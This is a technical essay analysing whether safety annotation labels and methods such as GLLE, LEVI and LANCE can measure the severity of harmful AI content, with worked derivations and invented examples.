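The calculation assumes the researchers used the default coding for ordered categories in R, their statistical software. The same assumption reproduces the 33-point rise for Indigenous raters, so it is probably correct.

These raters' answers separate benign conversations from the rest but don't rank the rest by severity. The differences between the debatable, moderate and extreme grades are small enough to be noise. Saturation can't be the reason, because a yes-rate of about 20% is far below 100%.

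A more likely reason is that the raters and the experts judged different things. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply, while the experts' grades were also meant to describe how adversarial the whole conversation was. If a user says something vile and the chatbot deflects it, the conversation may be extreme and the reply safe. Counting any "unsafe" answer also gives a reply that promotes a brand the same label as one that incites hatred. The expert grade "debatable" describes how likely people are to argue about a conversation, so the expert grades are also an imperfect measure of severity.

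DICES is therefore weak evidence against the threshold model, because a fair test would need raters and experts to judge the same thing. But it is a reason not to assume that more "unsafe" votes mean worse content.

### Whether each step on a scale means more harm

Graded ratings have a related problem, since some people may use only the ends of a scale or choose among its middle levels almost at random. Mishra and colleagues developed a test for this, called responsiveness to severity, and applied it to the image ratings from *Whose View of Safety?*. Ordinary raters had scored each image from 0 to 4 for harm, and expert raters had used guidelines to label it safe or unsafe.

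Suppose a rater scores images from 0 to 4, and experts call 10% of the images scored 0 unsafe, 30% of those scored 1, 50% of those scored 2, 70% of those scored 3 and 90% of those scored 4. The higher this rater's score, the more likely the image is to break the guidelines. For another rater, the shares might be 10%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 90%. This rater distinguishes the safest images from the worst, but an image scored 3 is no more likely to be unsafe than one scored 1. Mishra and colleagues use one metric for whether the steps are in order and another for how well the scores separate safe from unsafe images.

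The researchers compared groups defined by ethnicity, age and gender. Latinx and East Asian groups did worst at keeping the steps of the severity scale in order, though they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. Among East Asian raters, the share of images that experts called unsafe did not rise consistently as scores went from 1 to 3. When the researchers replaced the experts' labels with labels based on the other ordinary raters, Black groups did worst on both metrics.

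Black groups did not stand out in this way when measured against the experts' labels, so carelessness is a poor explanation for their results. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the crowd's collective judgment may miss harms that marginalised groups notice and the experts' guidelines cover. A low responsiveness score can therefore mean that a group ranks harms differently from whoever supplied the labels. The researchers warn against using the metrics to exclude groups.

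They found similar differences in 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity. Groups of raters for whom religion was important did worse on the order of the steps, and groups aged 18 to 24 had the best combined scores. The researchers note an earlier suggestion that young people may know the slang better on the sites the comments came from. If so, some of the disagreement between age groups was about what the comments meant, and the threshold formula would wrongly treat it as a difference in severity.

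Common measures of rank agreement, such as Kendall's τ, closely tracked the metric for separating safe from unsafe content, but were poor indicators of the order of the steps on the rating scale. A set of ratings can therefore have a fairly good rank correlation with a binary label even if the middle of its scale means very little.

The experts' binary labels limit this test too, because they don't show how far an image goes beyond the guidelines. If experts call 95% of the images scored 3 and 95% of those scored 4 unsafe, the test shows no difference between the two scores, even if the images scored 4 are much worse. Labels based on other raters' scores are more informative, because the researchers could place the cut-off at 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn.

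### Predicting how annotators will split

Bisharat and colleagues also trained models to grade cyberbullying and tested whether they could predict how the five votes on each comment would split. Their main analysis covers only comments that most annotators saw as cyberbullying. Annotators agreed unanimously on severity for just 4.1% of these comments.

Agreement increased somewhat with severity. All five annotators agreed on 16% of the comments for which "severe" got the most votes, compared with 5% for "moderate" and 2% for "mild". This may be partly because the rubric defines severe bullying by specific acts, such as physical threats and blackmail. But unanimity alone is a poor sign of severity, because 313 of the 392 unanimous comments were mild or moderate.

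A model trained on majority labels was overconfident, often giving most of the probability to one level when the annotators had split. Bisharat and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual share of votes for each level. If three annotators choose "moderate" and two choose "severe", a model that gives "moderate" all the probability scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, while one that predicts a 60–40 split scores 0. Even a perfect model would average about 0.069, because five votes are a noisy sample of what annotators think.

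The researchers then calibrated the model, adjusting its probabilities after training:

| Model | Average Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Confidence rescaled by one number, without using vote shares | 0.182 | 50% |
| Probabilities adjusted to fit vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Trained on vote shares, then adjusted | 0.137 | 70% |
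| Best possible | 0.069 | 100% |

Calibration thus achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement without retraining, and training on the vote shares as soft labels added little. However, making the model less confident achieved half of the possible improvement without any information about how annotators had split. On ConvAbuse, another dataset with graded abuse, the best calibration method achieved only 27% of the possible improvement.

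The calibrated model was better at matching the votes on average than at identifying which comments would divide people. The correlation between the confidence of the model trained on vote shares and the annotators' disagreement was only 0.12 before calibration and 0.14 after. The model's uncertainty scored 0.54 at detecting disputed comments, where 0.5 is chance. So even when a model is trained on thousands of split votes, its confidence is a poor substitute for asking several people about a particular text.

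This result also depends on graded votes. The annotators chose between mild, moderate and severe, and the model learned from their choices. Bisharat and colleagues found that the adjustment works about as well with one vote per comment as with five, but even a single vote gives a severity level. If the annotators had answered only yes or no, every comment in the main analysis would have had the same majority label, "cyberbullying". The study is therefore not evidence that a model can recover severity from binary labels.

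Researchers could run a more relevant test on the same data by reducing each of the five votes to yes or no and checking whether comments with five yes votes are more severe than comments with three. They would need severity ratings from other annotators, since otherwise the same votes would be used both to predict severity and to measure it.

### Why "uncertain" doesn't mean "moderate"

A scale with more than two levels can still fail to measure severity. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) describes AIMS, a dataset created by relabelling difficult requests from WildGuardMix, which is used to train guard models. Six students shared the labelling. For each request, they wrote a sentence about what the user wanted and chose one of four labels: completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful.

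When Ferrao and colleagues merged these into safe and harmful, 27.5% of the requests had a different label from the one in WildGuardMix. About 15% went from safe to harmful and 12% from harmful to safe. The researchers had selected requests to which an ensemble of classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65, so the 27.5% doesn't apply to WildGuardMix as a whole. When several of the students labelled the same request, they agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55.

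Some of the original labels were probably mistakes, though. A classifier trained on the students' labels had an average F1 score of 0.811, slightly higher than the 0.800 for a classifier trained on the original labels for the same requests. Dawid and Skene's assumption that annotators sometimes get the answer wrong is reasonable for such cases, where a harmless story can hide a harmful request or the reverse.

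The four levels of AIMS measure how sure the annotators were, although they look like a severity scale. Ferrao and colleagues intended the levels to measure certainty, and merged them for training. A request for an insult for someone with a hairy back is labeled "completely harmful", the highest level, while a request for a comedy sketch that uses misdirection about refugees is only "uncertain harmful". The insult would do little harm, but it is obvious what the user wants. The sketch could be harmless satire, or it could spread contempt for a vulnerable group.

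If someone numbered the levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 and treated the result as an intensity, the hairy-back insult would score 1, and so, presumably, would a clear request for bomb-building instructions. Homan and colleagues' coding has a similar weakness. It places "unsure" between "safe" and "unsafe", which suits a scale of certainty but not a scale of severity, because a rater may be unsure whether a text is harmless or catastrophic.

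Learning more about users' intent would affect the two kinds of scale differently. If annotators knew exactly what each user intended, most of the "uncertain" labels in AIMS would move to one end or the other, whereas a severity scale would still have mild and moderate harms in the middle. The earlier message about Friday, for example, would move from "uncertain" to "completely safe" or "completely harmful", but the possible harm was grave from the start.

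## How does label distribution learning infer degrees from binary labels?

Neither a binary label nor a split vote contains a degree of harm, but machine learning researchers have developed label enhancement methods that turn binary labels into degrees. The results closely resemble the soft labels that developers make from annotators' votes, but the extra detail comes from a different source.

### Training on votes

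Suppose three of five annotators call a text unsafe. A developer who trains on majority labels sets the target for this text to 1, while one who trains on soft labels sets it to 0.6. Either way, the classifier learns by minimising a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the targets. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

$$L=-\left[q\ln p+(1-q)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

where *q* is the target and *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to "unsafe". With a target of 1, a prediction of 0.6 costs 0.51 and a prediction of 0.99 costs only 0.01, so the classifier does best by being certain. With a target of 0.6, a prediction of 0.99 costs 1.85, and the cheapest prediction is 0.6 itself, at 0.67. A classifier trained on soft labels therefore learns to predict the yes-rate.

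The loss for a soft label is the average of the losses for the individual votes. Training on the five votes as separate examples would have the same effect, so the soft label contains no information beyond the votes.

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues tested soft labels on photographs in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust* (2019). Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, has about 50 human judgments for each of 10,000 small images, with ten categories such as cat, dog and truck. Compared with networks trained on single labels, networks trained on the share of votes for each category did better on images from other datasets and were harder to fool with small deliberate changes to an image. These vote shares measure how ambiguous a picture is, so a 60% vote for "cat" and 40% for "dog" does not mean that the animal is partly each.

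Soft labels have helped less in some later work. In Bisharat and colleagues' cyberbullying study, for example, training on vote shares added little once the researchers had calibrated the model.

Vote shares also give every annotator equal weight. In *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (2024), Cheng, Wu and colleagues trained a network to set each annotator's weight for each text. If three annotators have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first calls the text toxic, the soft label is 0.5, whereas the vote share would be 0.33.

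Cheng and Wu's team wanted to stop classifiers from relying on accidental clues. One chatbot answer in their data explains how to reach the dark web and adds a warning that begins "I must remind you that". A classifier may learn that this phrase appears in harmless answers and label this one harmless too. The team used 1,000 examples with trusted labels to adjust the weights until the classifier did well on whichever group of texts it handled worst. This classifier was more accurate than one trained on simple vote shares, both on average and for the worst group.

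This method assumes that every text has one correct label, and it sets the weights to help the classifier find it. A soft label of 0.5 is then the value that helped make the classifier accurate, rather than a yes-rate or a measure of severity.

Label smoothing is a simpler way to soften labels, and it needs no votes at all. The developer chooses a small number ε and moves every target slightly towards an even split between the *K* possible answers:

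$$q' = (1-\varepsilon)\,q+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With two answers and an ε of 0.1, every "unsafe" label becomes 0.95 and every "safe" label becomes 0.05. This discourages overconfidence but adds no information about the texts, so a playground insult and a bomb recipe that are both labeled "unsafe" both get 0.95.

### Labels that apply to a degree

The computer scientist Xin Geng introduced label distribution learning, in which each label has a degree between 0 and 1 that measures how well it describes an item. An item's degrees add up to 1, so a message that abuses someone and hints at violence might be 60% insult and 40% threat.

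Kou, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Label Distribution Learning with Biased Annotations by Learning Multi-Label Representation*, explain that soft labels are for problems where each item has one true label, while label distributions allow several. For example, a soft label of 60% insult and 40% threat means that the message is one or the other and we aren't sure which. As a label distribution, the same numbers mean that the message is both, but more of an insult.

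Collecting such degrees takes a lot of work. *Generalized Label Enhancement with Sample Correlations* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of SJAFFE, a set of 213 photographs of ten Japanese women. Sixty people rated each photograph for six emotions, such as anger and fear, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each photograph's label distribution is its average ratings for the six emotions, rescaled to add up to 1.

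Most datasets have only binary labels, so researchers try to infer the degrees. Some early methods used prior knowledge. For a face labelled as 30 years old, a method could put most of the weight on 30 and spread the rest over neighbouring ages in a bell curve. This is sensible because ages have an order and 29 is close to 30, but there are no levels between "safe" and "unsafe" to spread the weight over.

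*Label Enhancement for Label Distribution Learning* (Xu, Tao and Geng, 2018) formally defines the general task, which is to infer a label distribution for each item from its features and binary labels. Features are numbers that describe the item. For a text, they might be an embedding, a list of numbers from a language model that places similar texts near each other. The binary labels might be the 14 harm categories of BeaverTails, each marked 0 or 1.

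### How GLLE works

Xu, Tao and Geng's own method is called GLLE, short for Graph Laplacian Label Enhancement. It has three main parts.

The first is a map from features to degrees. If *x*ᵢ stands for the features of item *i*, GLLE calculates the item's degrees as

$$d_i = W\varphi(x_i)+b$$

where φ is a fixed transformation that lets the map follow curves, and *W* and *b* are numbers that the method has to find. Once it has found them, every item's degrees follow from its features.

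To choose *W* and *b*, GLLE minimises the sum of two penalties:

$$\sum_i\lVert d_i-l_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\lVert d_i-d_j\rVert^2$$

The first penalty grows as the degrees *d*ᵢ move away from the binary labels *l*ᵢ. The second grows when similar items have different degrees, and λ sets its weight. The similarity *a*ᵢⱼ of two items falls with the distance between their features, from 0.61 at a distance of 1 to 0.14 at a distance of 2. GLLE sets it to zero unless the items are among each other's nearest neighbours.

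An invented example shows what the two penalties do. Four remarks have binary labels for "threat", and each is similar only to the remarks directly above and below it. To keep the arithmetic simple, the map can produce any degrees. The last three columns give the degrees that minimise the total penalty when the combined weight on the difference between neighbours is 0.1, 1 or 10.

| Remark | Binary label | Weight 0.1 | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
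|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do that again and I'll slap you." | 1 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| "I know which way your daughter walks home." | 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| "Which way does your daughter walk home?" | 0 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| "Which school does your daughter go to?" | 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The method has turned two ones and two zeros into four different degrees. But the remark about the daughter's walk home gets a lower degree than the slap because it resembles a harmless question, although many people would find the remark more frightening. The degrees also depend heavily on the weight, which the labels don't determine. With cut-offs like LANCE's, the slap would be "critical" at a weight of 1 and "mild" at 10.

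Finally, GLLE makes each item's degrees add up to 1 with softmax, which replaces each number *z* with *e*ᶻ and divides by the total. When there are many labels, this step can assign most of the total to labels that annotators rejected. Suppose annotators flag a text for just one of the 14 BeaverTails categories, and the map reproduces the labels perfectly, giving 1 for that category and 0 for the rest. After softmax, the flagged category gets *e*/(*e* + 13), or about 17%, and the 13 rejected categories share the other 83%.

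### Similar texts, similar degrees

Without the similarity penalty, the best-fitting degrees in the example would be the binary labels themselves. The labels give every unsafe text the same value, so differences in degree between unsafe texts have to come from their features and an assumption about how features relate to degrees.

Shao, Xu and Geng (2017) explain this assumption, known as smoothness, in *Multi-Label Learning with Label Enhancement*. Items that are close in feature space are more likely to share a label, and Shao and colleagues infer that they are also likely to have similar degrees. This inference can be wrong. "I'll slap you" and "I'll shoot you" are close in wording and share the label "threat", so smoothness makes their inferred degrees more similar, even though the second threat is much worse.

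Smoothness also can't rank unsafe texts by itself. If a text, its neighbours and their neighbours are all unsafe, giving them all a degree of 1 makes both penalties zero. An unsafe text gets a lower degree only when safe texts are nearby. The ranking is therefore right only if severity increases with distance from safe texts, which is a separate assumption.

This may well hold for some kinds of content. Mild insults use much of the same language as friendly teasing, while strings of slurs don't. An embedding could place mild insults between teasing and slurs, and GLLE would then rank all three correctly. Weapon instructions might work similarly if vague ones resemble news reports and detailed ones resemble technical manuals.

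It fails when a small change in wording greatly changes the harm. "Take two of these tablets every four hours" may be ordinary advice, while "Take twenty of these tablets every four hours" could kill someone. An embedding that mainly reflects the topic would place the two sentences close together. If they were each other's only neighbours, with a weight of 1 on the difference, the safe advice would get a degree of 0.33 and the deadly advice 0.67, which is lower than the slap in the earlier example. A missing "never" in a warning about mixing cleaning products would cause the same problem.

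Items can also be close for irrelevant reasons. Zheng, Zhu and Tang point out in *Label Information Bottleneck for Label Enhancement* (2023) that a similarity graph of faces may group photographs by person instead of by emotion, and that shadows can cause errors in age estimation. Texts may likewise be close because they share a dialect, a format or a subject.

Zheng, Zhu and Tang compress the features and keep only what is relevant to the labels. This makes sense for faces, since knowing who is in a photograph doesn't help much in telling whether the person is angry. For severity it carries a risk, because relevance depends partly on predicting the binary labels. A detail that separates a slap from a shooting doesn't help predict a label that is 1 for both, so the compression may discard it. They do add a term for the gap between the binary labels and the degrees, but the method estimates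 those degrees itself.

### Degrees as hidden variables

Xu, Shu and colleagues, in *Variational Label Enhancement*, treat the degrees as hidden causes of the observed features and binary labels. Their method, LEVI, has two neural networks. An encoder takes an item's features and labels and estimates a range of likely degrees for each label. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the features and labels from degrees drawn from those ranges.

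The theory behind this is variational inference, a way of approximating probabilities that are too hard to calculate exactly. The exact probability of the degrees *d*, given the labels *l* and features *x*, is one of these. LEVI replaces it with a simpler distribution *q* and trains the networks to raise the right-hand side of

$$\ln p(l,x)\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln p(l,x\mid d)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\!\left[q(d\mid l,x)\,\Vert\,p(d)\right]$$

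The first term on the right rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty that grows as the estimated degrees depart from a standard bell curve centred on zero. LEVI also penalizes degrees far from the binary labels, much as GLLE does, except that LEVI treats a label of 0 as −1.

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the degrees measure harm severity. If 14 numbers have to contain enough information to rebuild a text's features, some of them may well represent its length or topic. Reconstruction would also be just as good if the sign of every degree were reversed, since a decoder could be trained on the reversed numbers. The penalty for departing from the binary labels prevents this reversal, but it pulls every text with the same label towards the same value, so it can't help separate a grave threat from a mild one.

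One version of LEVI uses a graph of similar items. The other has no explicit similarity term but still relies on a form of smoothness, because neural networks of this kind tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) changed how related items are found. Their method describes each item as a combination of others from the whole dataset, while GLLE uses only near neighbours. A second version also uses the binary labels to find related items, partly to reduce the influence of gender and identity in photographs of faces. In *Contrastive Label Enhancement*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) train networks to match each item's features with its labels. Their method also pushes the degree of every label marked 1 above the degrees of those marked 0. This comparison is between labels within one text, so it doesn't make a severe text score higher than a mild one.

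The most direct criticism of the earlier methods is in *Label Distribution Learning from Logical Label* by Jia, Tang and Jiang (2023). They object that methods like GLLE can give positive degrees to labels marked 0, as in the example with 14 categories. They also argue that keeping degrees close to the binary labels is a poor way to distinguish the degrees of positive labels, which all have the same binary value.

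Jia and colleagues therefore drop the penalty for departing from the labels and require any label marked 0 to have a degree of exactly 0. This is reasonable for a photograph that shows sky, mountain and sea but no people, but it causes a problem for safety data when a text has only one positive label. That label must get a degree of 1, because the degrees have to add up to 1 and all the others are 0. With just two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", every text gets a degree of 1 for its own label and 0 for the other, so the recovered degrees are identical to the binary labels. A text that annotators flagged for none of the harm categories has no valid distribution unless "safe" is one of the labels.

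### Testing on converted labels

To check inferred degrees, researchers need items with both binary labels and true degrees. Shao and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no such data existed, and Zheng, Zhu and colleagues gave the same reason in 2020 for making their own binary labels. Researchers usually take a dataset with known degrees, convert the degrees into binary labels by a fixed rule, and test how well a method can reconstruct the original degrees.

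The rule in the GLLE paper marks the label with the highest degree as 1, then the next highest, and so on until the marked degrees add up to more than 50%. All other labels become 0. Suppose a text is 45% insult, 30% threat, 15% privacy violation and 10% self-harm. Insult alone is below 50%, so the rule marks threat as well. A text with degrees of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% for the same four categories gets the same labels if the rule breaks the tie in favour of threat. With only "safe" and "unsafe" as labels, texts that are 51% and 99% unsafe both become "unsafe".

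Others have adopted the same rule, including Xu and Shu's team and *Data Augmentation For Label Enhancement* (2023). Shao and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5. They explain that the rule imitates people who add keywords to a picture, starting with the most relevant and stopping when the description seems complete enough.

The conversion rule differs from how people label harmful content. The BeaverTails annotators had to consider all 14 categories, so a message that is mostly insult but ends with a real threat should get both labels. The rule would mark only the insult if the insult made up more than half of the distribution. The rule also gives every item at least one positive label, whereas a safe text in BeaverTails has none. Finally, the rule's labels contain no errors, while the BeaverTails annotators disagreed with one another even about whether a text was safe.

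The standard measure of error is the Chebyshev distance, the largest error in any one of an item's degrees. These averages come from Xu, Shu and colleagues, who compared LEVI with earlier methods. The last column, added for comparison, gives the average degree (1 divided by the number of labels).

| Dataset | Labels | GLLE | LEVI without graph | LEVI with graph | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
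| SJAFFE (facial expressions) | 6 | 0.087 | 0.073 | 0.077 | 0.167 |
| Movie (film ratings) | 5 | 0.122 | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.200 |
| Yeast-spoem (gene activity) | 2 | 0.088 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.500 |
| Yeast-alpha (gene activity) | 18 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.056 |

LEVI improves on GLLE in every row, but how small the errors are depends on the size of the degrees. On Yeast-alpha, GLLE's error of 0.020 is more than a third of the average degree, which is 1/18. In the GLLE paper, Xu, Tao and Geng note that the true degrees in this dataset are almost equal. Someone who ignored the labels and guessed 1/18 for every degree might therefore come fairly close, and neither paper includes that guess in its comparison.

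Xu, Tao and Geng also point out that when degrees are almost equal, a tiny difference decides which labels the rule marks as 1. This makes the binary labels unstable and the degrees hard to recover from them. They trained one model on GLLE's degrees and another on the true degrees, and found larger gaps between the models' predictions on datasets with near-equal degrees.

Their artificial dataset is easier in a different way. They calculated its degrees from the features with a smooth formula, so nearby items have similar degrees. GLLE reproduced the pattern almost perfectly, which shows that the method works when its assumption is true. It did less well on real photographs of natural scenes with nine possible labels, where its average error was 0.296, slightly worse than an older method's 0.275.

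Ten of the 13 real datasets in the LEVI comparison record the activity of yeast genes. The labels are points in time during an experiment, and the degrees are how active a gene was at each. The binary labels come only from converting these degrees, since nobody judged whether a gene was active at a given time. Good results on this data suggest that label enhancement can partly undo a known conversion rule when similar items have similar degrees. They are weak evidence about labels that people gave under a safety policy, where the rule is partly unknown and similar items may differ greatly in severity.

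The original degrees can be unreliable too. Kou and colleagues argue that people find it harder to assign degrees than to say which labels apply, so the degrees they assign are more biased than the labels. In two datasets of emotions, binary labels derived from biased degrees were much closer to the truth than the degrees themselves. Their method uses these labels to correct the degrees, but it needs the biased degrees as a starting point, so it can't infer degrees from binary labels alone.

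### Sixty per cent of a small harm

Even perfectly recovered degrees might not measure severity, because they have to add up to 1. Suppose that we could grade how bad a text is as an insult and as a threat on a common scale from 0 to 10. If the severities are *h*₁ and *h*₂, their shares of the total are

$$d_1=\frac{h_1}{h_1+h_2},\qquad d_2=\frac{h_2}{h_1+h_2}$$

Multiplying both severities by ten leaves both shares unchanged. The scores in this table are invented.

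| Text | Insult severity | Threat severity | Insult share | Threat share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You muppet, I'm hiding your stapler." | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| Racist abuse that hints at an attack on the family's home | 9 | 6 | 60% | 40% |
| "Give me back my pen or I'll tell the boss." | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 100% |

The stapler joke and the racist abuse have identical label distributions. The pen remark is a trivial threat, but it has the highest threat share of the three. The shares can't even rank texts within one category, because a text's threat share falls whenever it also contains an insult, however serious the threat is.

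Real datasets lose information in the same way. In SJAFFE, a face that people rated 1 for all six emotions and a face that they rated 5 for all six would have the same label distribution, with one sixth for each emotion, so the distribution wouldn't show whether the expression was blank or an intense mixture.

*Fuzzy Label* (2025) criticises the same requirement because raising one label's degree means lowering another's, even though a landscape can be strongly "mountain" and strongly "water" at once. The paper proposes fuzzy labels instead, which, like Shao and colleagues' numerical labels, don't have to add up to 1. A text can then be labelled as both a severe insult and a severe threat. Removing the requirement allows a degree to represent an absolute level, but the method still has to infer that level from labels that are the same for mild and severe texts.

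Adding a "harmless" label is another way to let the distribution represent severity. The stapler joke could then be 90% harmless, 6% insult and 4% threat, while the racist abuse would be 0% harmless. But if annotators called both texts unsafe, both have a 0 for "harmless", and a method like GLLE can separate them only by how close they are to safe texts. The remark about the daughter's walk home would again look milder than it is, because it resembles safe texts.

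Label distributions can represent an absolute level when the labels are steps on a scale. In the Movie dataset, the labels are ratings from one to five stars, and a film's distribution is the share of viewers who gave each rating. A film with mostly five-star ratings has a different distribution from one with mostly one-star ratings, even though both distributions add up to 1. In the same way, a text that is 10% mild, 60% moderate and 30% severe would differ from one that is 80% mild. *D3O* (2026) develops label enhancement for ordered labels and aims to recover distributions that respect the order. However, it starts from labels that are already ordered, while "safe" and "unsafe" order texts only by which side of a single cut-off they fall on.

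## What do intensities inferred from safety labels measure?

LANCE applies label enhancement directly to safety labels. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the category labels of BeaverTails. For each prompt and its answer, it gives each of the 14 harm categories a number between 0 and 1, which they describe as a degree of risk. But in a simplified version of the method that we can solve exactly, the number is the probability of an "unsafe" label, moved partway towards one half.

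### From a prompt to a rewriting instruction

LANCE uses the language model RoBERTa to encode the prompt and answer together as a list of features. Two small networks take these features as input. One represents the meaning of the text as a list of numbers, *z*, each with a bell curve around it to express uncertainty. The other represents the risk as a list, *d*, with one number for each harm category.

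For each category, the risk network produces a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1. Raising the first of its two parameters shifts the distribution towards 1, and raising the second shifts it towards 0. Its average is the first parameter divided by the sum of both. Beta(1, 1) is flat, Beta(5, 5) peaks at 0.5, and Beta(9, 1) is concentrated near 1, with an average of 0.9.

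If any category scores 0.3 or more, LANCE has a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rewrite the prompt. The model's instructions come from a template filled in with the category, the score and a word for how much to change the prompt: "Minor" from 0.3 to 0.5, "Mild" from 0.5 to 0.8, and "Critical" from 0.8. The main chatbot answers the new prompt, and LANCE scores the new prompt and answer. This repeats until every category is below 0.3.

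Like the BeaverTails labels, the score therefore depends on the answer as well as the request. A request for a nerve agent followed by a polite refusal should score low. This is useful for deciding when to stop rewriting an answer, but a scale of request severity would still place the nerve agent request near the top.

### What the training rewards

LANCE learns by minimising a loss with five parts:

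$$L = L_{\text{text}}+L_{\text{labels}}+b\,(K_z+K_d)+g\,L_{\text{fit}}$$

The first two parts come from decoders like those in LEVI, the earlier method that treats degrees as hidden causes of the labels. One decoder rebuilds the text's features from both lists, and *L*<sub>text</sub> is its squared error. The other predicts the 14 binary labels from *d* alone, and *L*<sub>labels</sub> is the cross-entropy between its predictions and the real labels.

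The next two are penalties that keep the distributions from becoming too extreme. *K*<sub>z</sub> grows as the distribution of *z* departs from a standard bell curve, and *K*<sub>d</sub> grows as the Beta distributions depart from the flat one.

Finally, *L*<sub>fit</sub> compares *d* itself with the binary labels, again using cross-entropy. As in LEVI, this keeps the degrees close to the labels. The weights *b* and *g* set how much the penalties and the fit to the labels count. Zhang and colleagues don't report the values of *b* and *g*.

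### Nine votes out of ten

To see where the risk score settles, take a group of texts that the encoder cannot tell apart, and suppose that annotators flagged a share *p* of them for violence. If we leave out the decoders, the average loss for a distribution *q* over the violence score *d* is

$$b\,\mathrm{KL}[q\,\Vert\,\text{uniform}]-g\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[p\ln d+(1-p)\ln(1-d)\right]$$

where KL measures how far *q* is from the flat distribution and 𝔼 stands for an average over *q*. The flat distribution has a height of 1 everywhere, so the KL term is simply the average of ln *q*(*d*). That lets us combine the two terms:

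$$b\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln\frac{q(d)}{d^{\,gp/b}\,(1-d)^{\,g(1-p)/b}}\right]$$

The loss is lowest when *q* has the same shape as the expression below the line, which is the formula for a Beta distribution. The best distribution and its average are therefore

$$q^*=\mathrm{Beta}\!\left(1+\frac{gp}{b},\;1+\frac{g(1-p)}{b}\right),\qquad \text{average}=\frac{1+(g/b)\,p}{2+g/b}$$

If *g*/*b* is, for example, 8, the average is 0.1 + 0.8*p*. A group that annotators always flagged scores 0.9, one that they never flagged scores 0.1, and the "Critical" band starts where they flagged seven texts in eight (*p* = 0.875). Only *p* differs between groups of texts, so if annotators flagged every threat to slap someone and every threat to shoot someone, both kinds would score 0.9.

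*Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interprets formulas of this type as counts of imaginary observations. In LANCE's case, the flat distribution contributes one "unsafe" vote and one "safe" vote. The labels add *g*/*b* more votes, split between "unsafe" and "safe" according to *p*. When *g*/*b* is 8 and every label is "unsafe", nine of the ten votes are "unsafe". The total is ten whether the training data contained three labels for such texts or three thousand.

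Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove a more general result for any number of classes. They study networks that output a distribution over probabilities, whose width is meant to show how much the network doesn't know. With unlimited data, a broad family of training losses pushes the network towards a fixed target, which is the starting values plus the true label probabilities multiplied by a constant. The constant is the inverse of the penalty weight, which corresponds to *g*/*b* here. Consistent with the theory, accuracy in their experiments improved as the training set grew, but the measured uncertainty hardly changed.

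The ratio *g*/*b* also changes what LANCE's cut-offs mean. The table gives the share of similar texts that annotators must have flagged for the average score to reach each cut-off.

| *g*/*b* | Start rewriting (0.3) | "Mild" (0.5) | "Critical" (0.8) | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always reached | 50% | Never reached | 0.67 |
| 3 | 17% | 50% | 100% | 0.80 |
| 8 | 25% | 50% | 87.5% | 0.90 |
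| 100 | 30% | 50% | 81% | 0.99 |

At a ratio of 1, even texts that nobody flagged would score 0.33, so LANCE would never stop rewriting. The real system can't behave like that, because most of the safe prompts in one of its tests scored below 0.3. But the table makes it hard to read "Critical" as a level of harm, because changing a training weight could move a text in or out of that band without any change to the text or its labels.

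Scoring each category separately can also give a more dangerous text a lower score, because annotators may split their labels between categories. Suppose all annotators consider a plan to bomb a station unsafe, but half tick only terrorism and the other half only violence. With a ratio of 8, the plan scores 0.5 in each category and gets two "Mild" instructions, while an insult that everyone labels as offensive language scores 0.9 and gets a "Critical" one.

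### Degree, intensity or confidence

Zhang and colleagues use several names for *d*. They define it as a "degree of risk", call it an "intensity" when they set the cut-offs, and refer to "confidence levels" when they explain how LANCE handles borderline questions. A text can be high in one of these and low in another.

Some of the confusion may come from LANCE's two main predecessors, which define their degrees differently. LANCE's overall design follows LEVI, and Xu, Shu and colleagues say that LEVI's degrees are shares of a description, not probabilities that a label is correct. LANCE's numbers can't be shares, because they don't have to add up to 1. This works better for safety data, because adding an insult to a threat no longer lowers the threat's score.

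LANCE takes its formula for the Beta penalty from *One Positive Label is Sufficient* (Xu, Qiao and colleagues, 2022), which shares three of LANCE's four authors. That paper's method, SMILE, is for items, such as photographs, that have several correct labels but for which annotators marked only one. SMILE fills in the rest with soft labels, which the paper defines as the probability that a label applies to an item with given features. This definition matches the result of the derivation and suits SMILE's purpose, because filling in missing labels means estimating how likely each one is.

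SMILE also links each item to its nearest neighbours, whereas LANCE, like one version of LEVI, has no such graph.

Other safety researchers are clearer about what their scores mean. *ProbGuard* (2026) presents a guard system that estimates risk while a language model is still writing, where risk is the probability that the rest of the answer will be unsafe. Its training targets come from sampling possible continuations. A score of 0.3 therefore means that about three in ten continuations would be unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be.

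### Could the decoders add severity?

The derivation left out both decoders, and in principle they could make *d* more informative. The label decoder is less likely to do so, because it learns from the same binary labels. If two texts have the same chance of a flag in all 14 categories, the label decoder doesn't train LANCE to score them differently.

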